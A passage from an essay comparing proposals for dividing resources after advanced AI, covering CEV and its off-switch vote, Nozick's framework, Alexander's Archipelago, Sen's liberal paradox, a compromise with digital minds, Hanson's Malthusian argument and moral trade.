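People who disagree about who should have the hill might still agree on how to decide. In Arbital's example, two scientists believe in different masses for the electron, but both accept that experiments should settle it. An initial dynamic could look for that kind of agreement and let a court decide who gets the hill, without any growth. Arbital acknowledges that such agreement is easier before anyone has seen the answer. In the extrapolation, though, people know whatever the AI knows, so they could predict which side a court would favour. A lottery might win support when no court could, because people could not predict a truly random draw.

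In a comment printed under the Arbital page, a reader discusses whether abundance would settle conflicts over how much influence each person should have. The reader says equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators, which is an odd way to keep them from fighting the plan. The reader expects defenders of CEV to answer that "the pie is going to grow so much" that such conflict won't matter, and accepts this where people just want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and the reader considers these "almost necessarily in tension" because satisfying any of them takes resources.

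"Almost necessarily" is a little too strong, because wishes for the world that can be fully satisfied leave room for other people's wishes. The reader is right about the hill and about linear preferences, which value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Growth lets the AI leave people's own lives alone without anyone suffering for it, but it does not make leaving them alone any fairer when both sides want the same particular thing. A later section covers what bargaining could achieve between views that do not converge.

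Arbital's article on CEV also relies on abundance when it argues that vegans need not seize control of CEV to protect animals. The argument is that once superintelligent machines exist, most people seem unlikely to gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be decisive. With good meat substitutes, this probably works for factory farms, but not for the bull festival.

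### Cruel majorities and cruel minorities

CEV could also cohere on something terrible. In 2004, Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people turned out to care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% might agree on a rule that anyone with computing power may do what they like with it, including creating conscious minds and torturing them. None of the 80% would lose anything under this rule. Cheap computing would make matters worse by letting more people create and torture such minds.

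Yudkowsky refused to add a list of rights to rule this out, writing that if he set down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He did allow the programmers to stop the project, though not to steer its outcome. They could abandon it themselves or appoint a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and either approve it or stop it.

The later page calls this the "selfish bastards" problem and gives the off switch a more elaborate form, in three stages:

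1. The AI extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, and their combined volition votes yes or no on the result, without being able to amend it.
2. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this version too.
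3. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down.

Arbital's editors see poetic justice in the second stage, because people who would disregard everyone else given the chance have little reason to complain when others disregard that part of them. The scheme would probably block the worst results if the contributors are decent. But it gives them a vote that nobody else has, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. If two rival states were building such systems, each would have a reason to want its own people among the contributors.

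A much smaller group could cause trouble if the AI combined wishes by bargaining. In a model of Bostrom's, different views negotiate like parties in a parliament. In its original form, if the talks fail, a randomly chosen party becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, pointed out that this gives bargaining power to people who truly want others to suffer, and Yudkowsky added the objection to the page in 2023.

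Suppose that 1% of people would create a Hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would create a Heaven worth 1 to each other, that Hell is worth −100 and that no future at all is worth 0. If the talks fail, the majority can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would do better to give the 1% every galaxy in return for a promise not to build Hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

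Growth doesn't remove the problem if Heaven and Hell grow in proportion, because the sum stays negative. If people's capacity to enjoy Heaven reaches a limit while Hell becomes ten times worse, a cruel minority of 0.1% has the same effect that 1% had before. If instead Heaven becomes ten times better and Hell stays as it was, the minority would need to be about 9% to have that effect.

The essay on Putin's CEV gives a reason to hope for the last of these. It argues that a man who hates Bob needs only one Bob to torment, while satisfying a wish for children and flourishing could fill the cosmos. A reader replied that a thoroughly selfish ruler might not bother to fill the cosmos, in which case the terror and the flourishing would be about the same size. Commenting on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, another reader guessed that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy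 even when under no pressure, which is also the share in Cederborg's example.

The 2004 rule does not have this weakness, because under it the AI does nothing by default. If 1% want Hell and 99% strongly object, the wish fails, and the 1% have no chance of becoming dictator to trade away. They would have something to bargain with only if they could build a Hell without the AI's help and the AI let them. To stop them, the AI would have to use the lower bar for prevention, and Yudkowsky was no longer sure that this bar belonged in the initial dynamic.

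## Utopias made of many communities: Nozick and the Archipelago

Yudkowsky rejected separate wishes as a starting point, but two other writers start with separate communities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a society of many communities that people could found, join and leave as they liked. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), where every group that wants its own society gets an island. Neither scheme requires people to agree on how to live, but both need a place for each group.

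### Anyone may imagine a world

Nozick starts with a thought experiment. You imagine a world to live in, with whatever inhabitants you like, and it comes into existence. Its inhabitants can stay or imagine a world they prefer and leave for it, as can the inhabitants of any world they create. Nozick asks which worlds would last.

Nozick calls a world an association if everyone in it is free to leave for another world they imagine. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting association that they would rather belong to. If you imagine a world in which you are king and live off your subjects, they will imagine the same world without you and move there. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off on their own.

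Nozick argues that communities would compete for members as firms compete for workers. Suppose your presence is worth 100 to the other members of a community. They gain by admitting you as long as they give you less than 100 in return. If they offer you 60, another community can offer 70, and the offers keep rising until they are close to 100. Everyone therefore receives roughly what their presence is worth to the others, unless all the members have accepted a different rule, such as equal shares. In Nozick's thought experiment, people imagine the communities they would live in, so to prevent cheating he forbids them to imagine inhabitants who want most of all to be their slaves.

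Nozick presents this as an intuitive argument rather than a proof, and he is not certain that stable associations exist. For example, if a community of n people produced n² units of well-being and shared them equally, each member would get n. Everyone would gain by moving to a larger community, so no community would last.

The bidding also depends on people being able to leave a world or create a new one at no cost, as the blog post *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (A Thousand Nations, 2009) explains. If there were only ten worlds and nobody could add another, all ten could agree to offer you 60.

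### What Nozick concedes, and what he leaves out

Nozick's practical proposal, which he calls the framework, is a country in which many kinds of community exist side by side. He concedes that it falls short of the thought experiment in several ways:

- Nobody can create the companions they would like, so a community may fail because too few people want to live in it.
- Communities get in one another's way, and need some means of defending themselves and settling disputes.
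- It costs money to find out about other communities and to move to them.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

He adds that there will be only a limited number of communities, so many people will have to settle for the nearest match.

Every community needs a site, but his list leaves out the cost of one. Nozick himself partly bases a community's power to make strict rules on its members' joint ownership of their land. His theory of property offers latecomers little help. People may claim unowned land as long as nobody ends up worse off through losing the use of it, but Nozick does not count losing the chance to claim land as being worse off. On this theory, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it, but the sailor has no right to part of the island for a colony of his own.

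The government could not buy him one either. Nozick equates the framework with a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, but may not make some citizens pay to help others.

Much of Nozick's case for variety would hold in a poor or crowded world. He gives a long list of people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor and Henry Ford, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Even five kinds of community would let more people live roughly as they wish than one kind. He also thinks that nobody can work out the best society in advance, because people are too complicated. They have to try different communities, leave the bad ones and copy the good ones. A few communities are enough to begin this process, but anyone with a new idea needs somewhere to try it.

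### An island for every group

In Alexander's story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship and directions to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives ban sexual deviancy on their islands, Objectivists leave business unregulated on theirs, and people who want to lose weight settle islands where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

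Alexander wants to end arguments about indirect harm. Most people accept that a government may stop violence and theft. But if it may also ban whatever damages the moral fabric of society, each side can use that power against the other in disputes over tobacco advertising, gay marriage or home schooling. Separate islands would let each group settle these questions for itself.

A central authority called UniGov keeps the islands from harming one another. Its army, which all the communities fund, stops invasions and keeps any island from emitting enough carbon to threaten the rest. UniGov also forbids communities to broadcast to an island that doesn't want their media.

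UniGov's most important task is to protect children. Suppose some conservative Christians start a community on an island, and one of their daughters turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy, which will fly her for free to an island that suits her better. A young child might not know she can leave, or might feel too guilty to go. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands and how to leave. The capital, which UniGov runs itself, accepts anyone who has nowhere else in particular to go.

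Nozick raises some of the same problems without solving them. He thinks children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but notes that parents may not want them to know about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He also asks what people owe a community that paid for their education if they leave. Alexander suggests a higher tax on people who use one island's good schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

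UniGov could pay for the journey and guarantee a place in the capital, but it could not give away an island once people had settled them all. Alexander acknowledges that the real world lacks his "vast frontier of unsettled land". He also doubts that free land would be enough, because people may not use their right to leave. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, and the states differ on taxes, crime and gun control, yet few people move for political reasons because they have friends, jobs and families where they are.

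For now, he recommends subcultures, especially online ones, where people can choose their company and rules without moving house. He expects something like virtual reality after the singularity, when advanced AI would have transformed the world, but doesn't develop the idea. Simulated worlds could come much closer to Nozick's thought experiment than islands do, since a founder would need computers and energy rather than land. Computers and energy are still rival goods, but a group might need very little of them.

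### When every site is occupied

A small example shows how much depends on the empty islands. An island has ten sites, each with room for 1,000 people, and all ten are full. A community needs at least 900 people to support itself. In each community, 100 people dislike the rules, and these 1,000 dissidents all want to found the same new kind of community. Everyone earns $50,000 a year, and moving costs the equivalent of $1,000 a year.

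If an eleventh site were free, the founders would simply go there. The ten old communities would shrink to 900 people each and survive.

Without an eleventh site, the founders have to buy out one of the ten communities. A hundred of its members already support them, so they must persuade the other 900 to leave. Suppose each of the 900 asks for $10,000 a year, a fifth of their income. Each founder then pays $9,000 to the sellers and $1,000 to move.

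The table shows what happens when everyone becomes ten times richer but the amount of land stays the same. It assumes the sellers have logarithmic preferences for money, so they still ask for a fifth of their income.

| Income | Yearly cost per founder, free site | Yearly cost per founder, occupied site |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1,000 (2% of income) | $10,000 (20%) |
| $500,000 | $1,000 (0.2%) | $91,000 (18.2%) |

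Growth makes it almost free to leave when there is an empty site and barely helps when there is none, because the people who have to move have grown richer too. (A later section gives data on actual land prices.)

These costs also limit how badly a community can treat its dissidents. If an unoccupied site is available, a majority could take about $1,000 a year from each dissident before founding a new community became cheaper than staying. If every site is occupied, it could take about $10,000. Dissidents could still swap places with people in existing communities, which helps those who only want to escape bad treatment but not those who want a kind of community that doesn't exist yet.

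The sellers also need somewhere to live. The other nine communities have each lost 100 members, so there is room for exactly 900 newcomers. But the sellers will be small minorities living under other people's rules. Their old way of life has disappeared, because no new utopia can be founded on a full island without ending an existing one.

Some of the sellers may not be willing. If the community owns its site jointly and decides by majority vote, the 100 founders and 401 others can outvote the remaining 499. If each household owns its plot, any household can refuse to sell or hold out for a much higher price.

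Automation might help more than income does. If machines allowed 100 people to support themselves, each group of dissidents could split off on a tenth of its present site. Whether they could would depend on who owned the land. Nozick asks what people may take with them when they leave a community, but doesn't answer. A rule that let them withdraw their share of the land would do much to preserve the right to leave, and it would require no growth. But a commune founded on joint ownership might well reject such a rule.

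A larger frontier would postpone the problem. If ten communities doubled in number every 25 years, they would fill a thousand sites in about 166 years. With ten times as many sites, they would have about another 83 years.

Nozick does consider people who find it hard to leave for other reasons. He writes that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is more persuasive than "If you don't like it here, leave", because a person who has spent decades in a place has friends and roots there. His remedy is a contract in which a new member could require the community to pay compensation if it later changed its rules in specified ways. This should work well while communities compete for members, but when sites are scarce, newcomers compete for places and a community has less reason to agree to the clause. The contract also doesn't cover children born in the community, since they never signed one.

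### Two people and one book

The Archipelago would have trouble with some people even if it had endless islands. Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join theirs, but won't force anyone. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one pattern, and Nozick accepts that they will oppose his framework as long as others disagree with them.

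A person can cause a similar difficulty without wanting to force anybody. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) showed that two modest principles can conflict when people care about how others live. One is the Pareto principle, that society should rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. The other is a minimal form of liberty, under which at least two people each have some private matter that they alone decide. Sen's example of a private matter is whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which should be up to you even if most of your neighbours care which you choose.

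His proof uses two people, called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks nobody should read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

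Lewd has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He would rather read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Prude has the same right over his own reading and would rather not read it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto principle puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it under either the Pareto principle or one person's right to decide. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can satisfy both the Pareto principle and these individual rights for every possible set of preferences.

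*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes that economists normally expect any reasonable measure of social welfare to satisfy the first principle. Drexler's proposal also relies on changes that leave almost everyone better off. If Prude read the book instead of Lewd, both would be better off by their own standards, but Prude would be reading a book that he has every right to refuse.

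If Prude and Lewd lived on separate islands and Prude's island banned the book, Prude would still rather read it himself than have Lewd read it, and Lewd would still rather Prude read it. The three comparisons are only about who reads the book, so the circle would remain even if each man had his own galaxy.

Distance does help if Prude minds only the sight of Lewd reading. Nozick observes that people in a small community cannot avoid seeing what offends them, while the citizens of a nation may merely know that it goes on. An island of his own would spare Prude the sight, and UniGov's ban on unwanted broadcasts would stop others from transmitting it to him. More land can therefore settle disputes about what people have to see and hear, but not disputes about what others do out of sight.

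In Sen's theorem, liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle only when people have preferences about one another's private choices, as the economist Julian Blau showed. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung extended the theorem to people who understand the same events differently and found that the conflict can still occur.

### Sign a contract, or ignore the neighbours?

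One reply is that people can trade their rights. Prude can promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both get an outcome they prefer, and neither is forced. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a book passage in which the two make this agreement because their preferences are so strong.

This answers the charge that someone must violate Prude's rights to reach the better outcome. But the contract is hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, so someone would have to check what he does in private.

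More copies of the book would make matters worse. If only one copy exists, Prude doesn't need a contract, because he can read the book and then keep it from Lewd. If every shop has a copy, Lewd can still read the book after Prude does, so Prude has to rely on Lewd's promise not to.

Contracts can also produce strange results when the parties dislike each other. In an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Alice loves blue and hates red, while her neighbour Bob loves green and hates yellow. They detest each other so much that each would live in a house of a hated colour to make the other do the same. If they sign a contract, Alice will live in a red house and Bob in a yellow one, and both will consider themselves better off. A later section covers trades with better motives.

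Nozick instead thinks the mistake is to treat a right as a vote on how society should rank outcomes. In his account, people exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. If he has a right to live in Massachusetts and chooses to, nobody should rank the outcomes in which he lives in New York. On this view, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, unless they agree otherwise. This protects liberty, but Nozick accepts that people may end up with an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

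Sen also questioned the Pareto principle, and suggested that liberty may depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. A society could go further and ignore preferences about other people's lives when deciding what to allow. That would remove the paradox in a world of any size or wealth. Prude would lose his say over what Lewd reads, which most people would probably find reasonable.

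It seems less reasonable when the objection is that someone is being wronged. The campaigners against the bull festival believe that the villagers are harming the bull, so they don't see their view as a taste, like Prude's dislike of a novel. An abolitionist who objected to slavery on a distant island would also have a preference about others' lives, but few people would tell him to mind his own business. To treat these cases differently, a society has to decide whose interests count. Nozick gives rights in his thought experiment to "rational creatures", meaning any beings with the properties that give humans their full rights. He leaves open what those properties are.

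UniGov's right of exit would protect slaves who could reach an embassy, but animals cannot ask to leave. Small children cannot ask either, so Alexander lets UniGov overrule parents on every island. The islands would have to decide together, through UniGov, whether animals deserve a similar exception.

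## A small share for humans, the rest for larger ambitions

The Archipelago gives every group an island, regardless of how much it wants. Other writers would divide resources according to how much each side can use. People with modest wants would get enough to satisfy them almost fully, and the rest would go to those who can always use more.

The simplest scheme of this kind is the Milky Way example from the first section. The majority keeps our galaxy for a common-sense utopia, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take the others. Forethought thinks the utilitarians could get those galaxies through trade even as a small minority, because the majority would hardly miss them. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

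### The share in numbers

Suppose one party has the satiable preference from the first section, x / (x + 1) for x units, and the other has a linear one. If there are 1,000 units and the satiable party gets 10, it is 91% satisfied, and the linear party loses only 1% of what it could have had. If there were only 20 units, giving the satiable party 10 would take away half of what the linear party could have had.

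If the satiable party grows from one person to 1,000, all with the same wants, ten units divided among them leave each person about 1% satisfied. Bringing everyone to 91% would take 10,000 units, ten times as many as exist.

| Units in total | People with modest wants | Units they get | Satisfaction of each | Cost to the linear party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% | 1% |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 91% | 50% |
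| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 100% |

In the last row the linear party gets nothing at all, and the 1,000 people are still only half satisfied.

Under this bargain, abundance lets a small share of resources satisfy people with modest wants, but only if their number stays under control. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which would take about 700 years for humans multiplying at 1% a year but ten days for software that copied itself once a day.

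### Nearly everything for digital minds

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) applies the idea to conscious beings that run on computers. Some of these could be super-beneficiaries, which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Nozick had imagined such a being, the "utility monster", to object that utilitarianism seemed to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it.

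Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is 99.99% as good as the second. For ordinary humans, they suggest, it may be more than 90% as good as having everything, because an economy of digital minds would be many orders of magnitude larger than today's. Both sides should therefore be glad, before the outcome is known, to give up some chance of their preferred policy for a better chance of the compromise.

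The 90% figure needs more argument than the paper gives it. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the paper never explains how it reaches the figure. The post assumes the reasoning is that extra resources matter less to people who already have plenty. It adds that Bostrom earlier suggested a rich future might bring new and expensive ways for humans to live extremely well.

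How good a 0.01% share is for humans depends on the shape of their preferences. With the satiable preference above, 0.01% is 90% as good as everything once the total reaches about 90,000 units. With logarithmic preferences, where every tenfold increase adds one point, as in the first section, ten billion units are worth ten points and 0.01% of them is worth six, or 60% as much. The total would have to be 10⁴⁰ units for the share to reach 90%. The compromise is still much better for humans than getting nothing, but it is as good as claimed only if human wants run out, which a later section examines.

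Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being out of resources than humans. Three of them matter on almost any view of what makes a life go well. Software is quick to copy. A digital mind may need far fewer resources to stay alive than a human body does. It might also think thousands of times faster, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a government short of energy would have a powerful reason to favour the digital minds.

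The other six depend more on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, engineers could design digital minds that don't get bored, and might create pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Natural selection favored such pleasures less strongly, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, and no single meal improves that chance by a comparable amount. If well-being is getting what one wants, engineers could build minds with extremely strong wants, or with wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. If it is knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of all three than humans do. Finally, some much larger or smaller mind may produce more well-being from the same resources than a human-sized one, since it would be a coincidence if ours were the best size.

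Not all of these threaten the human share. A mind that wants only fourteen stars would be easy to accommodate, and it competes with humans only if somebody thinks it good to create as many such minds as possible. Although copying doesn't make any single mind more efficient, as the Forum post notes, it does the most damage to a scheme of small shares.

### Babies from garden waste

In the table, the people who hold the small share multiply. The scheme can also fail if digital minds multiply and have an equal claim to public money. Suppose taxes pay eight billion humans $40,000 a year each. If eight trillion digital minds qualified too, everyone's payment would fall to about $40. Shulman and Bostrom warn that an equal income would fall below what a human needs to live. Paying according to benefit would be no safer for humans, because the same sum might buy a human one more day of life or a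 digital mind one more year.

The Forum post replies that governments already pay more to people with greater needs. Few people consider disability benefits unfair to those without disabilities, so a government could pay humans more than digital minds without wronging anyone. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but it doesn't make the payments affordable. If each of the eight trillion minds needed just $100 a year, paying them would cost two and a half times the original budget, and their creators could double the number of minds the next day.

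Digital minds would also have most of the votes in a democracy with equal voting rights, so they could change the tax and property laws.

Shulman and Bostrom look for fair rules by asking what humans would accept if they had the same powers as digital minds. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, any welfare system would soon go bankrupt unless the law limited births. Parents might have to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. Rules that would be fair for humans with these abilities may be fair for digital minds too.

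In the example, a bond of 10 units for every newcomer to the satiable party would keep everyone 91% satisfied, and with 1,000 units in the world the party could never exceed 100 people. But the bond would make the right to have children depend on wealth. It would also have to apply to everyone, because any group that escaped it could soon outnumber the groups that obeyed.

Splitting one vote among copies is harder to defend over a long period. If someone makes 999 copies of themselves, each of the thousand gets a thousandth of a vote, which stops people from winning elections by duplicating themselves. But the copies then live their own lives and form their own opinions, and after several rounds of copying, most of the population could have almost no say in how it is governed. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that current human norms would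 not always be appropriate for digital minds. That may be true of equal votes, though people have often said the same about groups of humans they wanted to exclude.

### Hanson's return to subsistence

Robin Hanson argues that competition would make most beings poor again even if nobody planned it. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines can do human jobs. Investors build more machine workers as long as a worker earns more than it costs. The extra workers push wages down, and from then on wages fall as fast as computer prices. In his example, computer prices halve every two years, so after ten years wages would be about a thirtieth of what they were. They might well drop below what a human needs to live.

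Output meanwhile doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, so humans could grow much richer if they owned a fixed fraction of the capital. With Hanson's figures for growth and population, a fixed share of output would be worth more than 75 times as much per person after ten years. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

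In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan reported that he and Hanson had almost completely agreed in conversation, and summarized their view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that people grow richer as their numbers rise, and Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until poverty stops it. On this forecast, humans stay rich because they own land, capital and robots, while the robots live on their own wages.

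Caplan's *Good News About Subsistence* discusses a second argument of Hanson's, which also applies to flesh-and-blood humans. If people are free to choose how many children they have, some will pass on an inclination to have many, and a substantial part of the population will eventually double at least once a century. Hanson thinks the economy cannot keep doubling that fast forever, so income per person must eventually fall until people can barely afford to raise children.

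In a passage reprinted by the economics site Econlib (2009), Hanson put the median income of the time at about five times subsistence. A future with a thousand times today's wealth per person would be much further above subsistence. But if growth stopped and the population doubled every century, that gain would disappear in about a thousand years, which is very little time for a scheme meant to govern galaxies.

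The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), calls Malthus's logic inescapable for anyone who accepts the premises, and locates the problem in the premises. Most replies to Hanson attack them as well. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a LessWrong post, collects several:

- A world government could limit births everywhere.
- Nations with strong defences could limit their own populations and keep everyone else out.
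- A nation that spent too much on raising people and too little on machines might lose power to its rivals, and would have to change course.
- Growth might never stop, because nobody fully understands physics or what makes things valuable.

Hanson answered in the comments that his claims are mostly about median income. He wrote that well-defended nations might keep their own people rich, but that this would not keep the world's median high.

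That answer is nearly a concession to the small-share schemes, which need one protected group to stay rich however poor the median being becomes. Caplan similarly argues that parents who have few children and leave them land and shares can keep their descendants wealthy indefinitely, even though other families will outnumber them.

Someone must still enforce the limits. Another reader of the LessWrong post compared people to the cells of a body, which could divide until the food ran out. Chemical signals normally stop them, and the immune system kills most of the cells that don't respond. A society could perhaps control copying in the same way, but it would have to do so forever.

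It also matters whether the robots feel anything. Caplan remarks that if they have no feelings, their poverty harms nobody. But the minds in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise do have feelings, and the 99.99% is meant to give them wonderful lives. Minds whose pleasures cost little could be happy on a subsistence income, but competition would favour the minds that earn most from a given computer, whether or not they were happy. Owners might also erase each model as soon as a more profitable one came out.

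### Do ordinary wants stay close to home?

*Stratified Utopia*, a LessWrong essay from 2025, divides the universe by distance from Earth. It contrasts mundane values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend, with exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values concern the near future and places near Earth, and limited resources can satisfy them, whereas exotic values can use any amount of resources, anywhere. The author therefore imagines layers around the Earth. In the innermost layer, people still drive cars and go to work, but nobody lives in extreme poverty and there are no factory farms. Layers further out contain very long lives, virtual worlds and non-human minds, and the outermost contains matter arranged to serve values that nobody today would recognise.

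In a footnote, the author shows why both sides would agree. The mundane side values everything near Earth at 100 and everything far away at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each side began with half of everything, its share would be worth 50.5 to it. If the mundane side then traded its distant resources for the exotic side's near ones, each side's share would be worth 100 to it.

This depends on the mundane side caring little about the distant galaxies. If it also valued them at 100, the footnote's bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, would give it all the near resources and about a quarter of the distant ones. Each side would gain only half as much from the deal as before.

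The author gives several reasons why this could happen. People might tell an AI to make them as much money as possible, and the AI might claim galaxies that its owners have no use for. People who want to be richer than their neighbours might need distant property to stay ahead, though the author thinks they would probably compete for expensive land near Earth instead. Long conversations with a superintelligence might also convince people that "here" and "now" have no special importance.

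Forethought raises a related problem of timing. If everyone bargained today, people with limited wants might get most of what they want from a small share. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants could be linear in resources and far harder to satisfy. This is a reason to settle the division early, but an early agreement would bind people to the wants they had before they understood what they were giving up, as *Stratified Utopia* partly concedes.

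The author thinks a stratified utopia is about 5% likely, from rough odds on four conditions:

| Condition | Odds |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| The two still want different resources when the division happens | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

These are the author's guesses, and they may not be independent. For example, an AI able to enforce a division would probably improve both the first and the last.

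Attachment to places helps the scheme because no distant galaxy can replace Mecca or the Ganges, so believers have a reason to keep their share near home and let others have the stars. But the layers only divide Earth from the galaxies, which doesn't help when two groups want the same place on Earth. In the comments, the author mentions people who would mourn if the Third Temple never rose on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others who would mourn the Al-Aqsa Mosque if builders destroyed it to make room.

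A critic in the same comments objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person considers the natural world a pit of suffering, and another thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be torture for everyone in it. The critic sees no possible compromise because neither can accept the other's world.

The author replied that the scheme relies on the values people actually have. Those who see nature as mostly suffering tend to care about the total amount of suffering, so they care much more about distant galaxies than about one planet. The scheme would fail for someone who wanted no suffering on Earth in particular, but the author thinks such people are rare. The critic still objected that both people in the example exist and one of them has to lose.

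The reply works for people who care about total amounts. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible should accept wild animals on one planet in return for a say over a billion others. It doesn't work for people who think certain things are wrong wherever they happen. In one of the outer layers, vast numbers of tiny minds might live in constant euphoria. A citizen of the common-sense utopia could consider that harmless, silly or atrocious. If they consider it atrocious, distance doesn't help, just as a separate island did not stop Prude from minding what Lewd read. The uneven split makes this worse, because the objector has given up 99% of the universe to something they think nobody should do. Forethought warns that under majority rule the majority could ban things that a minority values highly, and creating these minds would be an obvious candidate for a ban.

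*Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that would stop information from travelling inwards, partly so that ordinary life on Earth would not seem trivial by comparison. People who wanted the euphoric minds not to exist would not be upset if they never heard about them, but they still would not get what they wanted. Without information from the outer galaxies, they also could not check whether anyone there was keeping the agreement.

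### Who protects the small share?

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it is easier to describe a future in which humans and machines both do well than to prevent one from overriding the other's interests later, when machines vastly outnumber and outthink humans.

The small share does have the advantage of offering little to steal. If the linear party in the first example holds 990 units and would lose them all in a failed attack, a 1% chance of failure is enough to deter it from seizing the other 10. With a share of 0.01%, a chance of one in 10,000 would be enough. In Drexler's example of two equal sides, deterring a linear side took a risk of about 44%. But if the humans could not resist and nobody came to their aid, an attack could not fail, and the linear party would gain by seizing even a tiny share.

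So the protection has to come from elsewhere. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would be enough if the parties signed while humans still had something to offer. Other large owners might also protect humans. If many held their galaxies under the same law that protected the Earth, each would have reason to worry when another broke it. That protection disappears if a single owner dominates, or if the owners agree that humans are an exception.

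Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share and pass this wish on to the successors they design. They compare this to societies' considerable spending on the elderly, the British Royal Family and the white rhino. The rhino is a less reassuring example, since poachers have nearly wiped out its northern subspecies.

Many people would object to parents who used genetic engineering to give a child specific loyalties, and a similar objection might apply to building minds that want to look after humans. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that the wish to respect humans could be mild enough not to interfere with the mind's own life. This seems reasonable if the mind is glad to have the wish,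 but its gladness should give its designers little reassurance if they designed it to be glad.

A mild wish might not last, however. If each generation had a 99.9% chance of passing it on intact, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand generations. Digital minds could get through a thousand generations very quickly, and those that dropped the wish could use the freed resources to make more copies of themselves. To prevent this, digital minds would need to inspect one another's designs and repair any that had drifted, including the inspectors' own. Humans could help set up such a system while they still decided which minds to create. Later they would have to trust it, because they could no longer follow the inspectors' work.

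## Moral trade between people with different values

The compromise between humans and digital minds is one example of how parties who disagree about what is right can sometimes each give up something they care little about to get something they care about more. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Ord (2015) defines moral trade as an exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

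In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has persuaded the other of anything. Paul gives up a little convenience, and Victoria gives up a few hundred dollars a year.

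### Two donors who cancel out

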